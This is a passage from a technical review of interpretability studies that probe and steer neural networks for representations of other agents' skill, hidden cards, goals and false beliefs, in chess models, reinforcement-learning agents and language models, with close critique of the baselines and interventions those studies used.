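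This is close to the experiment that Harding's misrepresentation criterion suggests. The random moves don't indicate how anyone will play from then on, but the probe's output is still "weak", and the network's moves match that output. The network treats skill as a trait in the sense that it applies its estimate from the first 20 moves to the rest of the game.

### One player's skill or the level of the game

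Karvonen probed only for White's rating. Chess websites usually pair people of similar strength, so a network could do well on this test by estimating a single skill level for both players. In Omori and Tadepalli's training data, the higher-rated player won only 53% of the time, about what the Elo formula gives for a gap of 20 points (they suspect that rating systems also exaggerate the advantage of higher-rated players). Because opponents usually have similar ratings, Omori and Tadepalli did not let their network use one player's rating to predict the other's. It might have learned to copy the number instead of judging the moves.

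Omori and Tadepalli's network has a separate output for each player, but it can still give almost the same estimate for both. In one fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, it estimated 1459 and 1460. They chose this game as an example of failure and blame the shortage of such strong players in the data, so it is weak evidence of how the network usually behaves.

The interventions don't settle the question either. Karvonen added the skill vector at every character of the game record, in both players' moves, and the random openings made both sides look weak. The network then played one side against Stockfish. Its score would have risen whether the vector represented "the player to move is strong" or "this is a game between strong players".

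No published study seems to have probed for each player's skill separately inside a model trained only to predict chess moves, though the test would not be difficult. A network that estimates only the overall level of the game would represent the average of the two players' ratings but not the difference. To look for the difference, a researcher could train a probe to predict White's rating minus Black's in games between players several hundred points apart. The probe would have to beat a baseline that uses the balance of pieces on the board, since the stronger player is usually ahead by turn 25. The researcher could then add the skill vector only at White's moves and check whether the network predicts better moves for White alone or for both players.

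Even if the difference were readable, the network might store skill by role instead of by color. It might represent "the skill of the player to move" and "the skill of the opponent", much as Othello-GPT labels discs "mine" and "yours", and these two values would swap every turn. The swap would barely affect a probe for White's rating as long as the two players' ratings are nearly equal.

### A simulated novice with an expert's information

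Other chess models receive the ratings as input. The model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) takes both players' skill levels as extra tokens at the start of the game record. Maia-2, a transformer trained to predict human moves, including mistakes, takes the board and the ratings of the player to move and the opponent. Because the user supplies the rating, a researcher doesn't need to test whether Maia-2 has inferred a player's strength, but can hold the board fixed, change the rating, and see what else changes.

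*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses this to examine what happens to Maia-2's chess knowledge when it predicts a novice's move. A low rating might remove information from the activations, including the threat that the novice overlooks, or it might leave the information there but reduce its influence on the predicted move.

They defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone, such as whether a knight is attacking two valuable pieces or whether the piece on d4 has more attackers than defenders. They then trained linear probes for each concept at each of Maia-2's 11 rating settings, with both players given the same rating. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only 0.57 percentage points between settings. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% at the lowest.

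These results count against the first possibility, but Maia-2's design makes them less surprising. A convolutional network processes the board first, and the ratings only change the attention patterns in the two transformer blocks that follow. The starting vectors h_0 in the residual stream sum are therefore the same at every rating, and anything that can be read from them will stay readable unless a later layer cancels it. A probe on h_0 would show how much of the 96% is present before the ratings have any effect.

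In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues froze all of Maia-2 except its output layer, a linear map from 1,024 numbers to move scores. For each of 71 concepts, they retrained this layer to pick the best move in positions where that move deals with the concept. In the lowest rating band, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on activations from the highest band and applied it to the lowest, it still reached 80.0%. So even when Maia-2 predicts a novice's blunder, its activations contain the information a linear layer needs to find the best move, in nearly the same form as in the highest band.

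The 14.4% figure depends on how Jiao and colleagues chose their positions. They used only those where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting, finds the best move at the highest, and switches only once in between. Accuracy at the lowest setting is therefore zero by construction, and the 14.4% comes entirely from the next setting up, which is in the same band. The gap between novice and expert would be smaller in ordinary positions. The retrained layers also had not become better at chess in general, since they mostly did worse than the original layer on positions chosen for other concepts. Some may have learned little more than to rescue a threatened piece on one particular square.

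In a third experiment, Jiao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with a concept and amplified them, without changing the output layer. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features, while the probes' average accuracy barely changed.

Maia-2 therefore uses the same chess knowledge to simulate a novice as it does to simulate a stronger player. When it predicts that a player rated 1100 will leave a rook to be captured, its activations still contain the information that the rook is under attack, and the lower rating changes only how the model uses that information to predict a move. This finding applies to facts that can be read off the current board. Jiao and colleagues did not test planning several moves ahead, where a low rating might well mean that the model computes less.

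Their probes also test for facts about the board, not about the player. Whether a rook is under attack doesn't depend on who is playing, but whether the player will notice depends on their rating. Maia-2 might also contain information about what the player will notice, and a probe trained to predict which threats the player will miss could look for it. The baseline for such a probe would be high, since the rating is an input to the model and some threats are easy for anyone to see.

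### What a higher rating changes

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied where in the network the rating has its effect, using Maia-3, which *Chessformer* (2026) introduced as the successor to Maia-2. Maia-3 learned one vector for weak play and one for strong play, and it represents every rating as a weighted average of the two, so changing the rating moves the model's input along a straight line.

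Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. Averaging the heads' layer numbers, weighted by the size of these changes, gives the average depth of the heads that matter for the move. Between the lowest and highest ratings, this depth increased by 0.88 of a layer for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, and by 0.52 to 0.55 for the same kind of attack by other pieces. It also increased by 0.21 to 0.32 for blunders, which become less likely as the rating rises, so the shift can't be just a sign of the model growing more confident in good moves.

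One head in an early layer, which seems to pick out valuable pieces, had about the same effect at every rating. Two later heads, at least one of which follows the geometry of knight moves, had four to eight times as much effect at the top of the range as at the bottom. This fits Jiao and colleagues' view that the model has the same information across ratings but uses it differently. The result does not quite confirm that view, because removing a head only measures how much it influences a move. A head with little influence at a low rating may be computing the same thing as it does at a high rating, or something else.

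A rating cannot describe a player completely. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tried to capture more about eight of the world's best players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna trained a similar network without any of their games, then learned a vector for each player from games against opponents outside the group. In one method, this vector replaces the rating on that player's turns. It starts as the vector for the player's rating, but training can move it off the line between weak and strong, and any movement off that line reflects something other than general skill.

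A second method adjusts the scores of the network's five most likely moves to suit each player's style. Hanna then had the simulated players play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same players that had been withheld from the models. The first method mainly improved the match in wins, draws and losses, and the second mainly improved the match in openings. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight style vectors to the eight players, the correct one fitted the real openings best.

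The style vectors evidently carry information about individual players, though much of it may be a preference for certain openings. But Hanna's program, not the network, tracks whose turn it is, inserting Carlsen's vector when Carlsen is to move and Nakamura's on the next turn. Karvonen's network receives no such input and would have to link each player's traits to the right moves by itself.

### Hidden cards and hidden strategies

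In poker, a player also has to consider what others know. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. They probed the model for *hand rank*, the category, such as a pair, that a player's cards make together with the shared cards on the table. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 98% of the time and a linear probe about 80%.

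Hand rank follows from cards that appear in the record, so decoding it is more like decoding the board in Othello than inferring something about a player. The gap between the two probes also makes it unclear how much the stronger probe computed hand rank itself instead of finding it in the model's activations. Accuracy was already high at the earliest layer, where the model has had little chance to combine the cards, and Kamel and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network.

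Their second target was *equity*, a player's chance of winning the hand. They hid every private card except player one's and trained another nonlinear probe to predict player one's equity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with equity estimated by simulation, so they account for about 35% of its variation. Kamel and colleagues connect this result to a belief state over the hidden cards. However, their derivation implies that if the model stores a belief state in its residual stream, a linear probe should be enough to read predictions from it, and they used a nonlinear probe.

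Even a probe that recovered an opponent's cards perfectly would be recovering a fact about the deal, like the shared cards on the table, though one hidden from player one. A probe for the opponent's mental state would have to recover something like what the opponent thinks player one is holding, or how readily the opponent bluffs. The two kinds of hidden fact interact, because how often an opponent bluffs affects what player one can infer from a bet. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and always bets when it is strong. If this opponent bets one weak hand in ten, a bet means a strong hand with probability 0.91. If the opponent bets half of all weak hands, the probability is only 0.67.

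Kamel and colleagues gave their simulated players traits of this kind, with random settings for how often to bluff, how readily to call and how much to bet. They report no probe for any of these settings. Even the best probe would probably have low accuracy, because each player gets a new style at the start of every hand and acts only a few times before the hand ends.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examined models' representations of an opponent more directly. The researchers had three general language models, including Llama 3.1 70B, play repeated two-choice games against an opponent who picks A or B with fixed but hidden probabilities. Linear probes estimated these probabilities more accurately than the models did when asked. But a linear predictor that had only the information in the prompt was nearly as accurate as the probes, since counting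 the opponent's past choices is nearly all the task requires. When the researchers steered the models towards a different opponent strategy, the models' play moved in the expected direction in around 70% of games, compared with 50% expected by chance.

They then told the models that the opponent was one of two types. When the prompt gave each type's probabilities of choosing A and B, probes on the larger models identified the type with more than 75% accuracy. When it gave only each type's payoffs, the model had to work out how each type would play, and probe accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance. Llama 3.1 still chose the best reply to the true opponent in 94% of these games, so it could play well against an opponent whose type the probe could barely identify.

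## What an agent is trying to reach

An agent's goals change faster than its skill, so a model has less behaviour to infer them from. A *goal* is an outcome that an agent's behaviour tends towards from different starting points and despite different obstacles. A *subgoal* is an outcome that the agent pursues in order to reach another, such as fetching a key to open a door. A *habit* is behaviour that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome. Any of these can help a model predict the agent's next move, so an accurate prediction does not show which of them the model has learned.

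### When one path fits both a goal and a habit

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a network that learned to predict the moves of simulated agents from observations of their behavior. Agents with sight and memory explored their world in search of a subgoal. Those that could see but not remember followed the walls, some keeping to the right-hand wall and others to the left.

Suppose an agent wants an object that lies at the end of the right-hand wall. It may take exactly the same path as an agent that simply follows that wall, and no one could tell the two apart from a recording of the path. If someone moves the object to the other side of the room, only the agent that wants it will change course. A probe that decodes "heading for the object" from the original recordings could be detecting either the goal or the wall-following habit. To find out which, a researcher has to test the probe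 on cases where the goal and the habit lead to different places.

### Reading subgoals from a model that predicts routes

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of goals in a model trained only to predict. The researchers trained sequence models on recordings of agents that had to visit coloured squares in a set order. In one environment, the agent walks on a 7 × 7 grid with four walls and eight colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot does a similar task with four colours, and the model predicts the forces at the robot's eight joints. The recordings include the agents' observations and actions, but not their tasks, goals or rewards.

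In the grid world, the colours come in four fixed pairs (0 then 1, 2 then 3, and so on). Each pair is one subgoal, and each training task strings three of them together. Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes on a six-layer transformer to identify the agent's current subgoal. The probes were right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from roughly the middle of the network, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy then stayed fairly high, though it fell near the output in models trained for more than 100,000 steps. The probes also gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent moved and the model received more evidence.

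However, 25% is too low a baseline, because in the training tasks only two pairs can follow each pair. After 0 and 1, for instance, the agent goes on to either 4 and 5 or 6 and 7. A guess based only on the pair just finished would be right 25% of the time for the first pair and 50% for the other two, or 42% on average if all the stages take equally long.

The last coloured square the agent stepped on is an even better clue. An agent that has just stepped on colour 0 must be heading for colour 1, since stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. A rule that uses this clue is always right during the second half of each pair, which brings its average to about 71%. Kobayashi and colleagues report no such baseline, and their probes score well below it. The model almost certainly uses the last coloured square, because it could hardly predict the next steps otherwise. Either it stores much of this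 information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the reported average includes steps that the 71% figure leaves out.

The jump from 30% to 50% still shows that the subgoal becomes easier to read halfway through the network, since every layer works from the same input. It does not show that the model infers goals from how agents walk. The rise over time does not show this either, because the subgoal becomes certain once the agent reaches the first square of a pair.

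A better test would use only the steps before that square. The ceiling is lower there too because, as Kobayashi and colleagues point out, an agent heading for red may start with the same steps as one heading for green. The grid-world agents followed a known shortest-path rule, so a researcher could calculate the exact ceiling with Bayes' rule, as in the hall with two doors.

### Making the model pursue a subgoal

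The interventions are stronger evidence. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the model and trained one *controller* per subgoal, a matrix U that changes the residual stream h at one layer:

h ← h + U h

A steering vector adds the same change at every step, whereas the change U h depends on what the stream contains at that step. In the grid world, each controller could read only 16 combinations of the stream's 256 numbers and write along only 16 directions. Kobayashi and colleagues trained each controller on labelled recordings to improve the model's predictions of agents pursuing that controller's subgoal.

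They then let the model choose the moves on a longer task with six pairs of colours, and switched on the matching controllers in turn. None of the five transitions between pairs occurs in the training tasks. The model completed the task at a high rate, and so did the robot model on its own new sequence. Without controllers, sampling moves from the model had around a one in a million chance of completing such a task.

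The squares and walls were in new places every time, so a memorised list of moves would not have worked. With a controller on, the model reached the right colours from different starting points and around different walls, which distinguishes a goal from a habit. But the researchers supplied the plan by choosing the order of the controllers and when to switch.

A trained controller could also contribute some of the skill itself, much as a powerful probe can do its own inference. But controllers generally worked better on models that had trained for longer, which suggests that the controller's contribution is not the whole explanation.

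A second network, the *metacontroller*, learned to generate controllers and switch between them without subgoal labels. During training, it had access to the whole recording, including future steps. Its switches matched the real changes of subgoal almost perfectly. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the metacontroller and the predictor together instead of freezing the predictor, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. The division into subgoals therefore seems to depend on what the predictor had already learned.

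They also tested whether the metacontroller's internal codes could redirect the robot. When they switched on a "go to blue" code at step 30, the robot reached its target in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without it. A code for a transition that never occurred in training raised success from 10% to 24%. The gains are modest, but the training recordings rarely show an agent turning away from one square to go to another.

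### Why goals are readable late but controllable from the middle

Probes could decode the subgoal well from the middle layers almost to the last, but controllers worked best near the middle. This is partly because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so information about the subgoal from the middle layers usually remains decodable near the output.

Changing the subgoal in a late layer is harder, because few layers remain to turn the new subgoal into a move. Going to red may mean stepping left in one layout and up in another, so the model has to combine the colour with the positions of the agent, the square and the walls. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this takes several layers, but a controller just before the output would have to do it in one linear step. A change made by a controller near the input may be overridden if later layers recompute the subgoal from the recorded steps.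 Hazineh and colleagues found a similar pattern for disc ownership in Othello.

### Agents that share out targets

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents that work together encode one another's targets. They trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error from rewards, so they were not directly trained to predict one another. Linear probes then predicted which landmark each agent would end up covering.

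Probes on the first hidden layer of one agent's network identified another agent's final landmark 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes on the network's raw input and second hidden layer were less accurate, and probes on its chosen actions did no better than chance. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model one another's intentions.

The set-up makes that conclusion doubtful. These networks have no memory, and their input includes the other agents' positions but not their velocities, so an agent's activations can't reflect how another agent has been moving. The probes did better than chance even at the first time step. The first hidden layer may just make it easier to read which landmark is closest to which agent. A linear probe on raw coordinates would largely miss this, since comparing distances is not a linear operation.

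The agents also have to divide the landmarks among themselves, so each agent's target is a clue to the others'. If they always chose different landmarks, a probe that could decode only the agent's own target would predict another agent's target correctly half the time. The baseline accuracy is therefore probably well above 33%.

The study is more convincing in showing that the probe's accuracy doesn't come only from the agents' habits. Agents trained with the standard method settled into fixed preferences. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the group covered all three landmarks, so a probe could predict its target without any information about the episode. To prevent this, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in every episode, and the 50–70% figure comes from agents trained this way.

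They also paired agents trained by the standard method with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which always went to its own fixed landmark. When landmark 3 was free for agent 3, the group covered every landmark in 78% of episodes. When the free landmark was 1 or 2, the group succeeded in only 5% and 2% of episodes, respectively. If agent 3 had been choosing its target according to where its partners were going, it should have done much better in those cases. Agents trained with shuffling did about as well with the Sheldons as with one another.

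### From corridors to a kitchen

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more thorough method, but used it on an agent's own plans. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its recurrent network (one that keeps a memory from step to step) has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Linear probes on these activations could predict which side the agent would next enter a square from and which way it would next push a box off that square. Probes on the raw board did far worse. The predicted moves formed routes from boxes to targets, and the agent sometimes switched a box to a different target.

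Bush and colleagues could make the agent take a longer route than it would have chosen by adding the probes' directions to its activations. In the last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route and 80.6% of the time for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions. The predicted moves are therefore part of how at least this agent decides what to do.

A 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, extends this method to two agents. They move on a 9 × 7 grid with three corridors, and each has a private goal at the end of one of them. Each agent can see its partner but doesn't know the partner's goal, and they lose reward if they collide. A linear probe on one agent's recurrent state predicted the partner's corridor with an F1 score of 0.344 at the start, about what chance would give, and 0.903 by step five. (F1 combines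 missed cases and false alarms in one number, and a perfect score is 1.)

The chance-level start is an improvement on the landmark task because the partner's starting position doesn't reveal its target. But by step five, the partner may already be in its corridor or right in front of it. The post gives no score for a probe on the raw grid, so the 0.903 may largely reflect the partner's position.

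Adding the probe's direction to the agent's state barely changed its behaviour. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random direction, by a factor of 1.35. The post suggests that the direction that best predicts the corridor is not the one the agent uses to choose its moves. The agent may also not need a record of its partner's goal, because it can see the partner and avoid it as they go. The post also acknowledges that both agents share the same weights. The network has learned to head for each corridor itself, so the decoded "intent" may come from that training instead of from watching the partner.

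The next step was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. The available agents compress the kitchen into 64 numbers before their recurrent layer, with no separate activations for each square. Adding a "dish" direction to those numbers lowered the team's score by 20 points, but this didn't show which dish was involved or whose it was. The project stalled before testing whether these agents encode a partner's goals, so it provides no evidence against that possibility.

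A recurrent state without a map can still carry information about a partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with partners who worked at different speeds on two tasks. Linear probes on an agent's memory predicted these speeds better as an episode went on. The probes did best when the agent could decide which task its partner worked on, and much worse when it could not.

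Speed is a trait, though, not a goal, and the partner's current goal in this experiment was whatever the agent told it to do. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) predicts a partner's intentions in Overcooked, such as picking up an onion. But it uses a separate network trained on labelled intentions, so it can't show whether an agent would learn to encode intentions without that training.

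### A language model's own goal

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's representation of its own goal. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a grid in text form and told it to reach the goal square one move at a time. A nonlinear probe classified the contents of each square with about 70% accuracy. On 11 × 11 grids, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Even on the largest grids, the nonlinear probe placed the goal less than two steps from its true position on average.

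Kobayashi's models had to infer a goal that was missing from their data, whereas this model's prompt included the goal's location. Having information about where the goal square is also isn't the same as having it as a goal, because a model told to avoid that square would need the same information. Researchers could separate the two by telling the model to reach another object on the same grid and seeing which parts of its activations change.

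The model's behaviour suggests that its instructions don't fully determine what it moves towards. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

After the model reasoned in text about its next move, the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and another probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the grid's layout towards representing the next action.

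They also tested whether the model's mistakes followed its decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires this kind of evidence, but there are only four possible moves, so a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance. A comparison with equally inaccurate random maps would show how often this happens.

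The interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions where they had decoded the map had no effect. It therefore remains unclear whether the model uses the information their probe finds.

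### Telling two agents' goals apart

No experiment seems to have shown that one model keeps two agents' goals separate. Matiisen and colleagues came closest, since they read all three agents' targets from each network, but those targets depend on one another, and nobody changed one to see whether the others stayed the same. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a network with one input for its own goal and another for its estimate of the other player's, so its designers built the separation in. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), one neuron tracked whether another agent was present and another tracked time spent inside a goal region, but neither tracked what the other agent was trying to reach.

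Such a test could follow an example from neuroscience. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) reports that activity in the human hippocampus represents the positions of the person, prey and a predator in mutually orthogonal subspaces. Each subspace contained very little information about the other positions, but a linear transformation could convert one map into another.

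A similar test for goals would need recordings of two agents whose goals are chosen independently. Researchers could look for a subspace for each agent's goal and then change the model's activations in one of those subspaces. If the model binds each goal to the right agent, its predictions should change only for the agent whose subspace they changed.

They would also have to rule out that the probe reads the goal from position alone. Suppose a red square lies ahead to the left and a green one equally far ahead to the right. One walker starts directly below green, steps left and then forward. Another starts directly below red, steps right and then forward. Both are now on the same square, midway between the colours, and both have just made the same move. If walkers always take a shortest path, the first must be heading for red, because its step left took it away from green, and the second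 must be heading for green.

A probe that used only the current position and the last step would be right half the time here, while the full path determines the answer. Any accuracy above 50% would have to come from information the model retained about the earlier step. The memoryless networks in the landmark study could not pass this test.

A test for habits needs a different baseline. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, and trained a network to predict each walker's destination. Their baseline ranked the places by how often the walker had gone there before, and their approximate upper bound on performance was a Bayesian calculation that assumes walkers take nearly shortest paths. The network also has separate outputs for what a walker wants and which places the walker believes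 are open, and changing either one shifts the predicted destination. However, they trained these outputs on labelled examples, so the network did not have to learn the distinction without labels.

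## What characters in a story believe

Where people go depends on their beliefs as well as their goals. Two people who both want the milk will go to different places if one thinks it is in the fridge and the other thinks it is in the cellar. Information about characters' beliefs can therefore help a model predict what they do next. Stories in which a character has a false belief are the most informative for testing whether a model represents characters' beliefs.

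### The false-belief task

Psychologists developed the *false-belief task* for children. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. If Sally had watched Anne move it, the right answer would be the box, and a child who ignored Sally and just named the marble's location would also be right. Sally's belief has to be false for the answer to show whether the child is tracking what she believes.

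A language model can do the task by predicting the next word. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes 192 short passages in which an object moves from one place to another while a character either watches or doesn't. The passages end in phrases such as "Dave looks for the book in the", and the test compares the model's probabilities for the two locations. Each passage mentions both locations twice, in varying order, so a model can't do well by always repeating the one mentioned last.

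The main probing studies use BigToM, a collection of stories generated from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker who didn't hear the order replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers add a statement about what the pitcher contains, which can be true or false in the story and, separately, true or false as far as Noor knows.

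| Noor saw the swap | Statement | True in the story | True as far as Noor knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | yes | no |
| no | oat milk | no | yes |

### Probes for the facts and for Noor's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave such stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last word. Probes on many heads, in all but the earliest layers, predicted whether the statement was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether the statement was true according to the protagonist's beliefs, but those on one group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. For some of these heads, a four-way probe could also identify both answers at once.

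Difficulty partly explains the contrast. The last column of the table follows the same exclusive-or pattern as disc colour in Othello, because the statement is true for Noor if it names the new milk and she saw the swap, or if it names the old milk and she didn't. A linear probe can score above 80% on this pattern only if the model has already combined the two facts.

Predicting the column for the facts requires much less. In stories like this one, a statement is true exactly when it names the milk that the story mentioned last. The probes for the facts may therefore detect little more than a matching word, although Zhu and colleagues take their widespread success as a sign that the model represents its own belief.

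Even the probe for Noor's belief detects only whether a statement fits her belief after the model has processed the story and the statement together. The activations might have contained "Noor thinks it is oat milk" before the model processed the statement, or the model might have computed the match only once it had the statement.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads whose probes performed best while the model answered two-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers for each version of the stories, and the percentage of stories where it got both versions right.

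| Direction added to Mistral-7B's heads | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| towards "true for the protagonist" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| away from "true in the story" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| towards "true for the protagonist but not in the story" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Without steering, Mistral did worse than chance on false beliefs because it usually chose what was really in the pitcher. Steering along the direction that best predicts the protagonist's belief had no useful effect, much like the corridor direction in the two-agent grid. Steering along the joint direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs but lowered accuracy on true beliefs by ten points, partly because some answers were in an invalid format.

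The joint direction might simply make the model name the old contents, whatever the protagonist saw. Mistral's results don't fit this explanation well, because the share of stories with both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. The results for DeepSeek-7B, the other model in the study, do fit it. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. Almost all of the gain came from stories where it now got the false-belief version right and the true-belief version wrong.

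### Size, training and wording

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probing on 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models, using the residual stream instead of single heads. Probes for the facts soon approached 100% accuracy. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, reached 95%, which supports the suspicion that this is an easy matching task.

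Probes for the protagonist's belief reached about 80% accuracy on Llama-2-13B but only about 60% on Pythia-12B. The comparison is informal, but both models are transformers of about the same size and were given the same stories, so architecture or wording alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text. Further training on instructions and human feedback raised accuracy by up to 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and instruction training raised it by up to 26 points in a Pythia model of similar size. Further training made little difference to the largest Llama-2, at 70 billion parameters.

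Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels, and these performed no better than chance. Probes that used only the few directions in which activations vary most kept most of their accuracy. Both results make it unlikely that the probes were memorising stories.

The representations were still fragile. Accuracy for the protagonist's belief generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement, and it fell when they added an irrelevant statement from another story. It also tended to fall when they specified that the statement was about the end of the story, which they had expected to help. Stating the protagonist's initial belief did help. Accuracy for the facts stayed at around 95% or higher throughout. One would expect this difference if identifying the facts requires only matching words, while identifying the protagonist's belief requires a calculation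 that extra text can disturb.

Bortoletto and colleagues' steering worked better than Zhu's. They made a steering vector from positive and negative completions of the same stories and added it to the residual stream. In Llama-2-13B-chat, accuracy rose from 84% to 97% on true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on false ones, and the share with both right rose from 47% to 91%. A vector that just favoured the old contents could not have raised both accuracies. They interpret their vector as a direction for taking another agent's perspective, but a vector made from contrasting completions could also represent something more general, such as whether a completion fits the story.

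### One story through the lookback mechanism

These probes show that the activations contain information about a character's belief, but not how the model computes it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Their stories are simpler than BigToM's. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" The prompt includes the rule that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw, and an instruction to answer "unknown" otherwise.

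The model first gives each character, object and drink an *ordering ID*, a label for whether it came first or second among things of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer get a "first" label, and Carla, the cup and coffee get a "second" label. These labels do not depend on the words themselves, so Ann in another story could have the same label as Bob.

The model then copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the position of the word "beer", which also holds the label for the first drink. It does the same with the labels for Carla and the cup at the word "coffee". Each drink's position now holds a record such as "first character, first object, first drink".

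When the question arrives, the words "Bob" and "bottle" in it pick up the labels from the story, and the model copies these to the last position in the prompt, the colon after "Answer". There they work as a *pointer*. The matching labels at "beer" are the *address*, and the information next to the address is the *payload*. An attention head at position t decides how much to take from an earlier position s by comparing a query vector q with a key vector k:

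weight(t → s) ∝ exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. When a pointer and an address come from the same label, their product q · k is large, so the head attends to "beer" and brings its payload forward. Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a *lookback* because the model goes back for earlier information when that information is needed.

The *binding lookback* fetches only the label "first drink". A second step, the *answer lookback*, uses that label as a new pointer to find the word "beer". The approximate layers are as follows.

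| Layers | Position | Information there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and objects in the story | their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | "beer" and "coffee" | the IDs of the character, object and drink |
| 34–52 | the final colon | the ID of the right drink |
| from 56 | the final colon | the drink itself |

If the question were about Bob and the cup, the pointer would combine "first character" with "second object". No drink has that address, and the right answer is "unknown".

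### Tests with mismatched labels

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on pairs of stories and copied activations from one run into the other. One test separates a label from the word it refers to. Suppose that in the original story the first drink is beer, and the question is about Carla's cup, which holds coffee. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is tea. If the activations at the final colon encode the word "tea", copying them into the original run should make the model answer "tea". If they encode only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both questions.

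Copying activations from layers 34 to 52 led the model to answer "beer", and copying them from layers after 56 led it to answer "tea". The experiment used 80 pairs of stories. It is hard to see how a general disturbance could produce this change from one specific answer to another.

In another test, the researchers swapped the two drinks' labels without changing the words. They reversed the order of the two sentences, then copied the activations for "beer" and "coffee" from that run into the original one. When they did this between layers 33 and 38, the model gave the wrong drink, although each position still had the right word.

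They also changed the labels on the characters and objects. When they let the drinks' records adjust, the answer stayed the same, because the pointer and the address changed together. When they froze the drinks' records, the pointer led to the other drink. This is good evidence that the model copies one label to both the pointer and the address.

The strongest evidence that the model represents agents comes from swapping only the characters' labels, leaving the object labels and the drinks' records unchanged. The model then answered a question with the other character's drink when the answer should have been "unknown". In the example, it would answer "coffee" when asked about Bob and the cup, because "Bob" now carries Carla's label. No experiment on goals has linked a property to a particular agent this clearly.

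### When one character sees another act

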